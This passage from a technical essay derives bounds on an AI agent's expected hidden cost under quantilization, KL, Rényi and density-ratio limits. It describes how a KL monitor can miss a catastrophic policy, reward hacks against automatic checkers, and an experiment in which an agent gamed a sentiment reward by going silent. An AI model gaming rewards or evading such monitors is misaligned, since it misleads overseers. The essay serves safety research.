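The constant C appears in both inequalities but not in the original cost bound, and this has caused some confusion. In a comment on Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a reader argued that the safety guarantee holds only if there is a ceiling on each action's hidden cost, which the reader defined as proxy utility minus actual utility. Jermyn agreed and said he doubted that useful bounds on the cost exist.

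For an exact quantilizer, the proof requires only that the average cost under γ be finite, since otherwise the bound is infinite and useless. It doesn't require a ceiling on the cost.

For example, suppose action i has base probability 2⁻ⁱ and cost 1.5ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The costs grow without limit but average 3 under γ. An exact 0.01-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 300, however it ranks the actions.

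The reader's point becomes correct once there is total variation error. If an approximate agent moves 0.001 of probability onto action 50, its expected cost rises by about 640,000. Moving the same probability onto action 100 instead adds about 4 × 10¹⁴, with the same total variation error. A more accurate approximation would not help, because moving any positive amount of probability far enough down the list can make the expected cost as large as one likes. Likewise, if all we know about an agent is that its excess mass is at most some positive number, only a cap on cost can limit its expected cost.

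A known limit on the agent's density ratio can replace the cap on costs. If an agent exceeds a ratio of 100 on some actions but never exceeds 1,000, its expected cost is at most 1,000 times the base average, even if costs have no cap. Nuradha and colleagues prove a result that can supply such a limit when the list of actions is finite. The largest density ratio is then at most M + δ/p, where p is the smallest base probability. For the trader P, this gives 10 + 0.05/0.05 = 11, which is exactly P's largest ratio.

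In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose that no action is rarer than the catastrophic one. With an excess mass of 0.001, the largest ratio is then at most 100 + 0.001/10⁻⁹, or 1,000,100. The base average is 0.001, so the expected cost is at most about 1,000, as before. The results agree because a finite average already caps the cost of every action that γ can take. An action with base probability γ(a) can't cost more than E_γ[c]/γ(a), or its contribution alone would exceed the average. Here that cap is 0.001/10⁻⁹ = 10⁶, the cost of the catastrophe.

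This implied cap doesn't help much when each action has an extremely low base probability, as when actions are long pieces of text. There is no cap for actions with base probability zero, which an exact quantilizer never takes but an approximate agent may. Jermyn's scepticism is therefore justified for systems that people could train. There may well be a worst possible outcome, and so a finite C, but the engineer has to make the error proportionally smaller as C gets larger.

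Even without any cap, a limit on excess mass still says something about how often serious harm occurs. The probability of any event under P is at most M times its probability under γ, plus δ. And under γ, the probability that the cost reaches some level t is at most E_γ[c]/t, since otherwise the average would be higher. Together these give

P(cost ≥ t) ≤ (M/t)·E_γ[c] + δ.

For the agent with M = 100 and an excess mass δ of 0.001, the probability of a cost of 10⁶ or more is at most about one in a thousand, whether or not costs have a ceiling. As the cost threshold t rises, this bound falls towards δ but never below it, so it can't rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm of any size.

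## What a small KL divergence permits

A very large density ratio adds little to the KL divergence, because the divergence takes the logarithm of each ratio and weights it by how often the agent takes the action.

Suppose an agent takes the one-in-a-billion catastrophic action 1% of the time and otherwise imitates γ. Its density ratio on that action is ten million, which has a natural logarithm of 16.1. Multiplied by the action's 1% probability, this adds 0.16 nats to the KL divergence. Every other action is 1% less likely than under γ, which subtracts 0.01, so the total is 0.15 nats. The exact 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence from γ of 4.6 nats, about thirty times as large, yet its probability of taking the catastrophic action is at most 10⁻⁷. If the action were a thousand times rarer under γ, the agent's density ratio would rise a thousandfold, but its KL divergence would rise by only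 0.07 nats.

### The most a rare event can gain

Let B be any set of actions, with probability b under γ and p under P, and suppose that KL(P‖γ) ≤ d. Forgetting everything about an action except whether it belongs to B can't increase the KL divergence. (Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality.) What remains is the divergence between two biased coins:

kl(p, b) = p·ln(p/b) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ d.

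Now write out the logarithms. The terms p·ln p and (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) add up to at least −ln 2, their total at p = ½. The term (1 − p)·ln(1/(1 − b)) is never negative, so dropping it leaves p·ln(1/b) − ln 2 ≤ d, or

P(B) ≤ (d + ln 2)/ln(1/b).

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) proves the bound this way. The bound is the simplest case of a result that statisticians use to show that no method can reliably tell many hypotheses apart. *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026), a text on systems of interacting particles, has a very slightly stronger version with ln(1 + 1/b) in the denominator.

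In the running example, d is ln 100 and b is 10⁻⁹, so the bound is 5.30/20.72, or 0.256. Solving kl(p, b) = d exactly gives p = 0.249, which an agent can reach by taking the catastrophic action about a quarter of the time and imitating γ otherwise. This agent has the same KL divergence from γ as the exact quantilizer, so an engineer who monitors only that divergence can't tell them apart, but the agent's expected cost is about 249,000 instead of at most 0.1.

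The next table repeats the calculation for other base probabilities, always with a KL divergence of ln 100.

| Base probability of the event | Limit for the exact 0.01-quantilizer | Highest probability at the same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.38 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.25 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁸ | 0.02 |

A limit on KL divergence keeps rare events somewhat rare, but squaring an event's base probability only about halves the highest probability the agent can give it.

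A much stricter limit on KL divergence wouldn't solve the problem. An engineer relying on KL divergence alone would have to keep the agent within about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ nats of γ to hold the probability of the catastrophic action to 10⁻⁷. Such an agent could differ from γ in fewer than one decision in 2,000, so it would hardly optimise, and the limit would also rule out the quantilizer.

KL divergence also gives only a weak bound on excess mass. If B is the set of actions whose density ratio exceeds M, then p/b is at least M, and the same two-coin formula gives P(B) ≤ d/(ln M − 1). The excess mass over M is at most P(B), so it obeys the same bound. With d = ln 100, M must be about 10²⁰ to bring the bound down to 0.1. This is also why Block and Polyanskiy's sampler needs about 10²⁰ draws when the only guarantee is a KL divergence of ln 100.

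### Small errors measured from the quantilizer

An engineer who trains an agent to imitate the quantilizer would measure the agent's error as its KL divergence from Q, and hope for much less than 4.6 nats. Suppose the error is 0.01 nats and the catastrophic action scores in the top hundredth, so that Q gives it a probability of 10⁻⁷. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the implications of this error depend on the direction in which it is measured.

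KL(P‖Q) averages over the actions the agent takes. Solving kl(p, 10⁻⁷) = 0.01 shows that the agent may take the catastrophic action with a probability of about 0.0012. That is 12,000 times the quantilizer's probability, and the expected cost is about 1,200. (The simpler formula with ln 2 gives 0.044 here, since ln 2 swamps a small d.)

KL(Q‖P) averages ln(Q(a)/P(a)) over the actions the quantilizer takes. Suppose the agent takes the catastrophic action with probability ε and otherwise copies Q. It then takes every other action slightly less often than the quantilizer does, by a factor of 1 − ε, so the divergence is −ln(1 − ε), or roughly ε. An error of 0.01 nats therefore permits the agent to take the catastrophic action with probability about 0.01, for an expected cost of about 10,000. The result is the same whether the quantilizer takes that action with probability 10⁻²⁰ or never, because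 the action contributes little or nothing to the average.

The first direction, KL(P‖Q), therefore gives better protection, but it is usually infinite. If the agent has any chance of taking an action below the cut-off, where Q is zero, then P(a)/Q(a) is infinite for that action, and so is the divergence. The divergence is therefore always infinite for a neural network that gives every possible text some probability.

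A large KL divergence in either direction also doesn't reliably indicate that an agent violates the cost bound. Best-of-100 satisfies the bound for q = 0.01 with no error term, but its KL(P‖Q) is infinite because it sometimes picks an action below the cut-off. Its KL(Q‖P) is 0.50 nats, which for an arbitrary agent would permit a catastrophe probability of 0.39.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes a similar problem in language-model training. A model trained on n samples may give some rare response zero probability, which can make the KL divergence of the data from the model infinite. Yet the density ratio can stay within a modest limit on all but roughly 1/n of the data's probability. KL divergence, which is an average log ratio, can also be small when one action has an enormous ratio.

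### Pinsker's inequality

The usual way to turn a KL divergence into a statement about probabilities is Pinsker's inequality, which holds in both directions:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2).

If KL(P‖Q) is 0.01 nats, the total variation distance between P and Q is at most 0.071. That bound alone would allow a catastrophe probability of 0.071 and an expected cost of about 71,000, sixty times the highest expected cost that the KL divergence allows.

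Pinsker's inequality is so loose here because the same limit applies to every event, and a given KL divergence allows larger changes in the probabilities of common events. Raising an event's probability from 0.50 to 0.57 takes only 0.01 nats, whereas raising it from 10⁻⁷ to 0.07 takes about 0.88. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a short proof of a refined version that depends on the event's probability, b. For a rare event, it replaces the 2 under the root with ln(1/b), which lowers the limit in the example to about 0.025, still twenty times too high. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's upper bound on total variation distance exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing.

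Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply Pinsker's inequality to models trained against an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for code. A "hack" is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. In their idealised model, training starts from the reference policy and maximises the acceptance rate minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. They show that this divergence never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate, so the probability of a hack changes by at most √((1 − p₀)/(2β)).

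If half of the reference policy's answers pass, guaranteeing a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats requires β = 50, a heavy penalty for a reward that only runs from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality then allows the probability of hacks to rise by up to 7 percentage points. For hacks with a base probability of one in 10,000, the two-coin formula gives a much tighter bound, limiting their total probability to 0.4%. Moya and colleagues point out that with either bound, hacks stay rare only if they were rare under the reference policy and the KL divergence is small. The penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction, so it can't guarantee that hacks become less common.

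### When KL divergence does limit cost

KL divergence gives a useful limit on expected cost when very high costs are rare enough under γ. The relevant result is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any t > 0,

E_P[c] ≤ (KL(P‖γ) + ln E_γ[e^(t·c)])/t.

The proof starts by reweighting γ by e^(t·c(a)) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence of P from this distribution is KL(P‖γ) − t·E_P[c] + ln E_γ[e^(t·c)]. KL divergence is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality.

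The engineer may choose the t that gives the lowest bound. In the running example, choosing t so that e^(t·10⁶) = 10⁹ gives a bound of about 256,000, which is the event bound multiplied by the cost of the catastrophe. The best t gives 249,000, which is the exact worst case.

The result is much better for a cost with no extreme values. Suppose that under γ the cost reaches x with probability e^(−x), so that it averages 1. An agent within ln 100 nats of γ then has an expected cost of at most 7.6, whereas the cost bound alone would allow 100. A quantilizer that happened to select the costliest 1% of actions would average 5.6. For a cost like this, controlling KL divergence therefore limits expected cost nearly as well as controlling the density ratio.

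The inequality gives no finite bound if E_γ[e^(t·c)] is infinite for every positive t. An example is the earlier case in which action i has base probability 2⁻ⁱ and cost 1.5ⁱ, and the exact 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 300. An agent only 0.01 nats from γ can give action 50 a probability of about 0.0004, for an expected cost of about 250,000. It can instead give action 100 a probability of about 0.0002, for an expected cost of about 7 × 10¹³. The achievable probability falls by about half while the cost of the action grows more than 600 million times, so the agent's expected cost has no finite limit.

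How much this failure matters depends on the cost. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies quantities whose tails fall more slowly than any exponential but whose mean, variance and higher moments are all finite. In one example, a selector looks at n random values, takes the largest with a probability proportional to 1/ln n and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, the KL divergence that measures how much the choice depends on the values stays bounded, but the expected value of the selection grows without limit.

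For a cost that reaches x with probability e^(−√x), however, the expected cost grows extremely slowly as the agent exploits rarer events. An agent 0.01 nats from γ could reach an expected cost of 1,000 only by exploiting events with a base probability of around e^(−100,000). An engineer could reasonably ignore the missing guarantee for this cost, but not for costs like 1.5ⁱ. Nobody knows which case applies, because nobody has specified the cost function.

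### Rényi divergence

Researchers who estimate the probabilities of rare failures met this problem before AI researchers did. In *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) argue that the identity behind the Donsker–Varadhan inequality doesn't help with rare events, where relative error matters more than absolute error. In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) add that KL divergence controls only the mean of the log density ratio, while rare events require controlling all its moments.

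The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, raises the density ratio to a power before averaging:

D_α(P‖γ) = (1/(α − 1))·ln Σ γ(a)·(P(a)/γ(a))^α.

Atar's and Birrell's groups also divide D_α by α, so their figures are smaller. As α falls to 1, D_α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the average squared ratio, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. It never decreases as α grows. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) shows that D_α changes continuously with α wherever it is finite, and that discarding information never increases it for any α.

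The higher orders distinguish the agent from the quantilizer, which KL divergence could not do. The table uses the running example and assumes that each ordinary action is rare.

| Order α | Exact 0.01-quantilizer | Best-of-100 | Agent that takes the catastrophic action a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 17.9 |
| ∞ | 4.6 | 4.6 | 19.3 |

The quantilizer has the same figure at every order because its density ratio is 100 on every action it takes.

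A limit at one order gives a cost bound through Hölder's inequality, which separates the average of a product into a moment of each factor. Write M for e^(D_α) and s for α/(α − 1). Expected cost under P is the average under γ of the density ratio times the cost, so

E_P[c] ≤ (M·E_γ[c^s])^(1/s).

As α goes to infinity, s falls to 1 and the inequality becomes the original cost bound. For an event with base probability b, the inequality becomes P(B) ≤ (M·b)^(1/s), which Atar and colleagues derive from a more general formula. With M = 100, the probability of the catastrophic action is at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ at order 2, 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ at order 4 and 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ at order 10. The corresponding expected cost is at most 316, 5.6 and 0.5. Making b a hundred times smaller lowers the order-2 bound tenfold, a far larger reduction than a bound on KL divergence gives.

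Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues use bounds of this type in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) to study how a rare event's probability changes with a model's parameters. The order-2 case also appears in work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the reward model's error on the language model's own responses by the product of the square roots of two averages: the average squared density ratio and the average squared error on the training data.

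The same product slightly improves the estimate of how far best-of-n can magnify reward error. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that bounds the average squared ratio for best-of-n by n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. If the root-mean-square error under the base model is ε, the expected error of the selected response is then at most about √(n/2)·ε. For n = 100, this bound is 7.1·ε, compared with 10·ε from the largest ratio alone.

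Hölder's inequality also requires more of the cost than the original bound does. For the costs 1.5ⁱ, the moment of order s is finite only if s is below about 1.71, so α must be above about 2.4. A limit at order 2 therefore guarantees no bound on the expected cost, while a limit of ln 100 at order 3 keeps it below about 108. The exact quantilizer also satisfies the order-3 limit, so its bound improves from 300 to about 108 for anyone who knows the cost's moment of order 1.5.

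Birrell and colleagues consider a limit on the largest ratio too strict for many purposes. They want to test models fitted to scarce data, such as the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries, where the true distribution may well have a heavier tail than the fitted one. Their objection matters less for a quantilizer, because the agent's designer can impose the limit by sampling from γ, than for a trained policy, whose largest ratio nobody may be able to establish.

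### From exponential reweighting to quantilizing

Taylor proposed using Rényi divergence to define a family of agents that includes the quantilizer. Each agent chooses P to maximise

E_P[U] − λ·D_α(P‖γ),

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 1, the best policy has P(a) proportional to γ(a)·e^(U(a)/λ), so each extra unit of estimated utility multiplies an action's probability by the same factor. At α = ∞, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio. For any given largest ratio 1/q the best policy is the q-quantilizer, so the optimum is a quantilizer whose q depends on λ, U and γ.

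Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy for the orders between, given a fixed limit on the divergence and a reward with a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). Unless the limit is loose enough for the agent to choose only top-scoring actions, the density ratio is zero below a cut-off score u and proportional to (U(a) − u)^(1/(α − 1)) above it. At order 2, the ratio rises linearly from the cut-off. As α grows, the exponent falls towards zero and the ratio above the cut-off approaches the quantilizer's constant ratio. High orders are safer because an action with an exceptionally high score gets little more probability than one with a good score.

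In the trader example, at the other end of the family, the 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 1.50 nats from γ, borrows half the time and has an expected utility of 2.50. An agent that uses exponential reweighting at the same KL divergence borrows 64% of the time and has an expected utility of 2.56. Its density ratio on borrowing is 12.7, above the quantilizer's limit of 10. If borrowing has a hidden cost of 20, the agent's expected cost is also 12.7.

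An agent that follows the exponential formula exactly may still be much safer than its KL divergence guarantees. Its density ratio on any action is at most e^((U(a) − E_γ[U])/λ). If no action scores more than 4.6·λ above the average under γ, the ratio never exceeds 100, and the agent satisfies the cost bound for q = 0.01. If the score comes from a pass-or-fail checker and half of the reference policy's answers pass, the exact optimum less than doubles the probability of any answer, whatever the penalty. In the running example, the agent would take the catastrophic action a quarter of the time only if it scored that action about 19.6·λ above all the others. A heavy-tailed error in the score can produce gaps of that size, and the bound on the density ratio doesn't apply to a policy that has not reached the exact optimum.

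Taylor acknowledged that at any finite order the agent may still give some actions much more probability than γ does. Another weakness is that the proposed training method estimates the divergence from samples of the agent's own actions, using the largest ratio in the sample at α = ∞. If the agent takes the catastrophic action with a probability of 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the quantilizer's limit, a sample of 10,000 actions will not include it about 90% of the time, and the estimated ratio may then look acceptable.

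The choice of divergence therefore depends on what an engineer is willing to assume about an unknown cost. The table lists the assumption each limit requires, from strongest to weakest. The last column applies each limit to the one-in-a-billion catastrophe, using the tightest value that still allows the exact 0.01-quantilizer.

| Limit on P relative to γ | What the cost must have under γ | Bound on expected cost | Highest expected cost in the example |
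|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most δ | A cap C | E_γ[c] + C·δ | 990,000 |
| KL divergence at most d | A finite average of e^(t·c) for some t > 0 | (d + ln E_γ[e^(t·c)])/t | 249,000 |
| Rényi divergence of order α at most ln M | A finite moment of order s = α/(α − 1) | (M·E_γ[c^s])^(1/s) | 316 at α = 2 |
| Density ratio at most M | A finite mean | M·E_γ[c] | 0.1 |

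## A learned model in place of the trusted base distribution

The cost bound is relative to whatever distribution the agent samples from. An engineer who has only a record of trusted behaviour must fit a model to that record and sample from the model. Write γ̂ for the model's distribution. An exact quantilizer built on γ̂ satisfies

E[c] ≤ (1/q)·E_γ̂[c].

This limits its harm relative to the model, whereas the engineer wants a limit relative to γ.

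If the model assigns each action at most κ times its true probability, γ̂(a) ≤ κ·γ(a), then the expected cost is at most (κ/q)·E_γ[c], the same bound as for proportional errors in copying the quantilizer. The condition cannot be weakened for rare actions, because an action whose probability the model overstates could rank first and account for all the cost.

Suppose instead that γ̂ has an excess mass of δ over κ·γ, and that no action costs more than C. Selection can multiply the excess along with everything else, so

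E[c] ≤ (κ·E_γ[c] + C·δ)/q.

If an agent that imitates the quantilizer puts excess probability δ on some actions, this adds at most C·δ to the expected cost. The same excess in the base distribution can add C·δ/q, which is a hundred times as much at q = 0.01.

This problem comes from generalisation, not from a short record. An agent without a model could pick at random from the best 1% of the recorded actions. The record is a batch of draws from γ, so the argument for finite batches limits the density ratio to 100, averaged over the records that people might have produced. But this agent can only repeat what somebody has already done in the same situation. A model can handle new situations because it generalises, which means giving probability to actions that nobody has taken.

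### What maximum-likelihood training penalises

Developers usually fit such a model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The loss on a recorded action a is −ln γ̂(a). With enough data, minimising the average loss amounts to minimising KL(γ‖γ̂).

This is the more permissive of the two directions of KL divergence. It penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to a recorded action, but only slightly for giving a little probability to actions that never occur.

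The table applies this to the one-in-a-billion catastrophe, assuming that the quantilizer ranks the catastrophic action first.

| KL(γ‖γ̂), in nats | Highest probability of the catastrophe under γ̂ | Highest probability under a 0.01-quantilizer built on γ̂ | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.31 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁴ | about 100 |
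| 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁴ | about 0.01 | about 10,000 |
| 10⁻² | 0.00995 | 0.995 | 995,000 |

With an error of 0.01 nats, an agent that only imitates the model takes the catastrophic action about 1% of the time, best-of-100 sampling takes it 63% of the time, and the quantilizer almost always takes it.

These are worst cases because all the stray probability falls on an action with the highest score. If it falls on gibberish that scores badly, the quantilizer discards it. The dangerous errors put probability on actions with high estimated utility.

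An engineer also can't easily check how large the error is. *The Coverage Principle* points out that the KL divergence depends on γ's probabilities, which nobody knows. Developers measure the cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence plus the entropy of γ, so a measured loss of 2 nats could include 0.01 nats of error or 0.5. The paper's results on density ratios don't help because they limit γ/γ̂, whereas the cost bound needs a limit on γ̂/γ.

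In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that models can overstate probabilities even when the training text contains no errors. Their proof turns a model into a test of validity, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The test is often wrong where true and false statements are hard to tell apart. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least about twice the test's error rate, provided that the model is well calibrated and false statements far outnumber true ones.

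Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An error-free γ assigns every wrong date zero probability, so no finite κ exists. Wrong birthdays are mostly harmless, but the result means that ordinary training produces this kind of error. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) adds that, with realistic amounts of data, the bound depends almost entirely on the share of facts that appear once and on the model's miscalibration. A developer can therefore push the error rate below that share only by making the model's probabilities less accurate in some other way.

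### Measurements on rare and impossible text

To measure errors in individual probabilities, researchers need a γ whose probabilities they know. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made one by training a GPT-2 language model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treating its output as an artificial language. They then trained new models on a million sequences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

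The new models gave the test sequences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sequences. Training on 30 million sequences reduced it at first, but the improvement levelled off.

To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sequence, swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens (words and word fragments). The model's probability estimates were about right after a few edits and too high after more. So of two sequences that were equally rare in the artificial language, the model tended to understate the probability of the one drawn from the language and overstate that of the heavily edited one, and overstatement is the error that breaks the cost bound.

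The models were small and are now old, but their task was easier than learning a real language, because they were GPT-2 models learning text generated by another GPT-2 model. The mangled sequences were mostly nonsense, so they would rank low under a sensible score.

Tokenisation offers a second test, on natural text. A tokeniser splits any text into tokens in one standard way, so the training data never contain the other splits, and their probability under γ is exactly zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that language models nevertheless give every string of tokens some probability, because they use a softmax function to turn raw scores into probabilities.

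*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) measured how much the loss fell when invalid next tokens were excluded. It fell by 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ nats per byte of text for a model with one billion parameters and by 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for one with seven billion. Both errors are small, but making the model seven times larger removed less than a third of the error. Even the smaller figure corresponds to about 0.02% of the probability per byte going to invalid tokens, which is some 200,000 times the base probability of the catastrophic action.

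### Cutting off the tail

If models put too much probability on things that never happen, an engineer could truncate them by setting their smallest probabilities to zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) treats a language model as a mixture of the true distribution over next words and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution. Training encourages smoothing as a hedge against unexpected words. Truncation tries to undo it by removing words that only the smoothing makes possible.

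Under this assumption, truncation can restore a limit on the ratio. Suppose smoothing makes up at most 20% of the model and spreads evenly over 50,000 words. A word that nobody would use then has a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the engineer removes every word with a probability below 8 × 10⁻⁶, at least half of each remaining word's probability comes from the true distribution, so before rescaling the model overstates no remaining word's probability by more than a factor of 2. At a cut-off of 0.0003, which Hewitt and colleagues give as an example, the factor is close to 1. They prefer a cut-off that falls when many next words are plausible. People judged long documents generated this way more plausible than those from earlier methods.

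The assumption of nearly uniform smoothing is the weak point. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday may give each date a probability of about 1/365, or 0.0027, nine times the cut-off. Truncation removes scattered noise but not plausible mistakes, which are the ones more likely to score well. It also works one word at a time, so a harmful plan in common words passes through. (Any overstatement per word can compound over a long output as well.)

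Applying the cut-off to whole sentences would not solve this. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) tested models on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They found that a model's probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the sentences being compared have nearly the same meaning. A sentence's low probability is therefore weak evidence that nobody would write it.

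Truncation also removes some real behaviour. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often it would have prevented five open models from choosing the words in 5,261 human-written texts. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens excluded about 18% of the tokens people had used. Cut-offs of the kind Hewitt and colleagues proposed excluded 4–5% at their least restrictive settings. Removing real behaviour is the safer error for the cost bound, because it makes the agent less human without making unseen actions more likely, apart from a small rescaling.

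The same measurements suggest that the tail contains more than noise. With a cut-off of 0.0003, the removed tokens held about 4% of the models' probability, and people chose them 4.2% of the time. If most of the tail were smoothing, people would have chosen from it much less often than the models predicted. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that this aggregate match doesn't establish calibration. The tail can have the right total probability even if individual tokens in it have a thousand times too much.

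### When an agent exploits the imitator's uncertainty

Better prediction may not remove the problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an agent that maximises an imperfect reward while a KL limit keeps it close to an imitator of trusted people. They first note that the agent can diverge greatly from the people even when both diverge little from the imitator. For example, if people never take some action, but the imitator and the agent both take it with probability 0.005, the agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the people's is about 0.005 nats, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

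Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns an initial weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave and updates the weights on the record. Each extra bit in the length of a hypothesis's program halves its initial weight.

For any hypothesis that fits the record and any kind of event that has never happened, there is a slightly longer program that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts that people will pursue near-maximal reward. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original hypothesis. This ratio stays the same until the event occurs, because both make identical predictions up to that point. The imitator then assigns a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to a permanent switch to reward-seeking. An agent that makes the switch therefore diverges from the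 imitator by at most about Δ bits over its whole lifetime, even if no person would ever act that way.

The addition can be short because it has to describe only the event, the reward and a search for a good policy, and adding up rewards is a simple rule. More training data helps only by including more of the simplest unprecedented events, which then stop being unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

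This argument also applies to quantilizing over whole courses of action, because the switching agent's density ratio to the imitator is also at most about 2^Δ. A quantilizer with q = 2^(−Δ) has the highest expected utility of any agent within that limit, so it earns at least as much of the flawed reward as the switching agent does. But at q = 0.01, the limit corresponds to fewer than 7 bits, and a program that recognises a new event and searches for the best response is surely longer than that, so the theorem is more worrying for strong optimisation than for mild quantilizing.

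Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that is weak by current standards. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent started from Mixtral and had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode.

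With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned the agent half of the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget establishing the silence at the start, and continuing it used little of it. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and rated the original model better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

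A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so they conclude that the agent is probably further from real teachers than from the model. Their guess is reasonable, but nobody measured how often such transcripts occur in the training data, and some of the silence may come from badly formatted web pages. The experiment shows an agent steering an imitator into simple, unhelpful behaviour within this budget. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple in general.

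### Imitators that underestimate

The proposed remedy replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". It uses an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) that is designed to underestimate the probability of each action. The imitator keeps the hypotheses with the most weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of these hypotheses correctly describes the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does.

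This is the condition the cost bound requires, with κ = 1, so a quantilizer built on such an imitator would satisfy the original bound.

The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the hypotheses disagree, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. A quantilizer could ask less often, because it needs only enough probability to fill its top fraction. At q = 0.01, it could act alone whenever the lowest probabilities added up to at least 0.01.

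The guarantee depends on the imitator keeping enough hypotheses to include the true one. To ensure this with high probability, the designer must set the threshold for keeping a hypothesis below a small fraction of the true hypothesis's initial weight. If human behaviour takes a long program to describe, that weight is tiny, and the imitator keeps many hypotheses that disagree. Its requests for help still become rare eventually, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over time.

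Nobody can compute this imitator, and how to approximate it is an open question. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers the relevant hypotheses.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a similar, practical method. It uses k models, at least s of which the user believes are safe, without knowing which ones. The sampler draws an output from one model chosen at random and computes the probability that each model assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it declines to answer. For any set of harmful outputs, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the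 s safest models. If an agent chose the best of n such outputs, the factor would be at most n·R.

In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit-card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and with R = 4 it always gave an answer. With so few prompts, though, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

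Two safe language models may assign quite different probabilities to the same long text, in which case the sampler usually declines to answer. If the models all learned to imitate the same people from the same data, they may all overestimate the probability of the same action, and then even the lowest estimate is too high.

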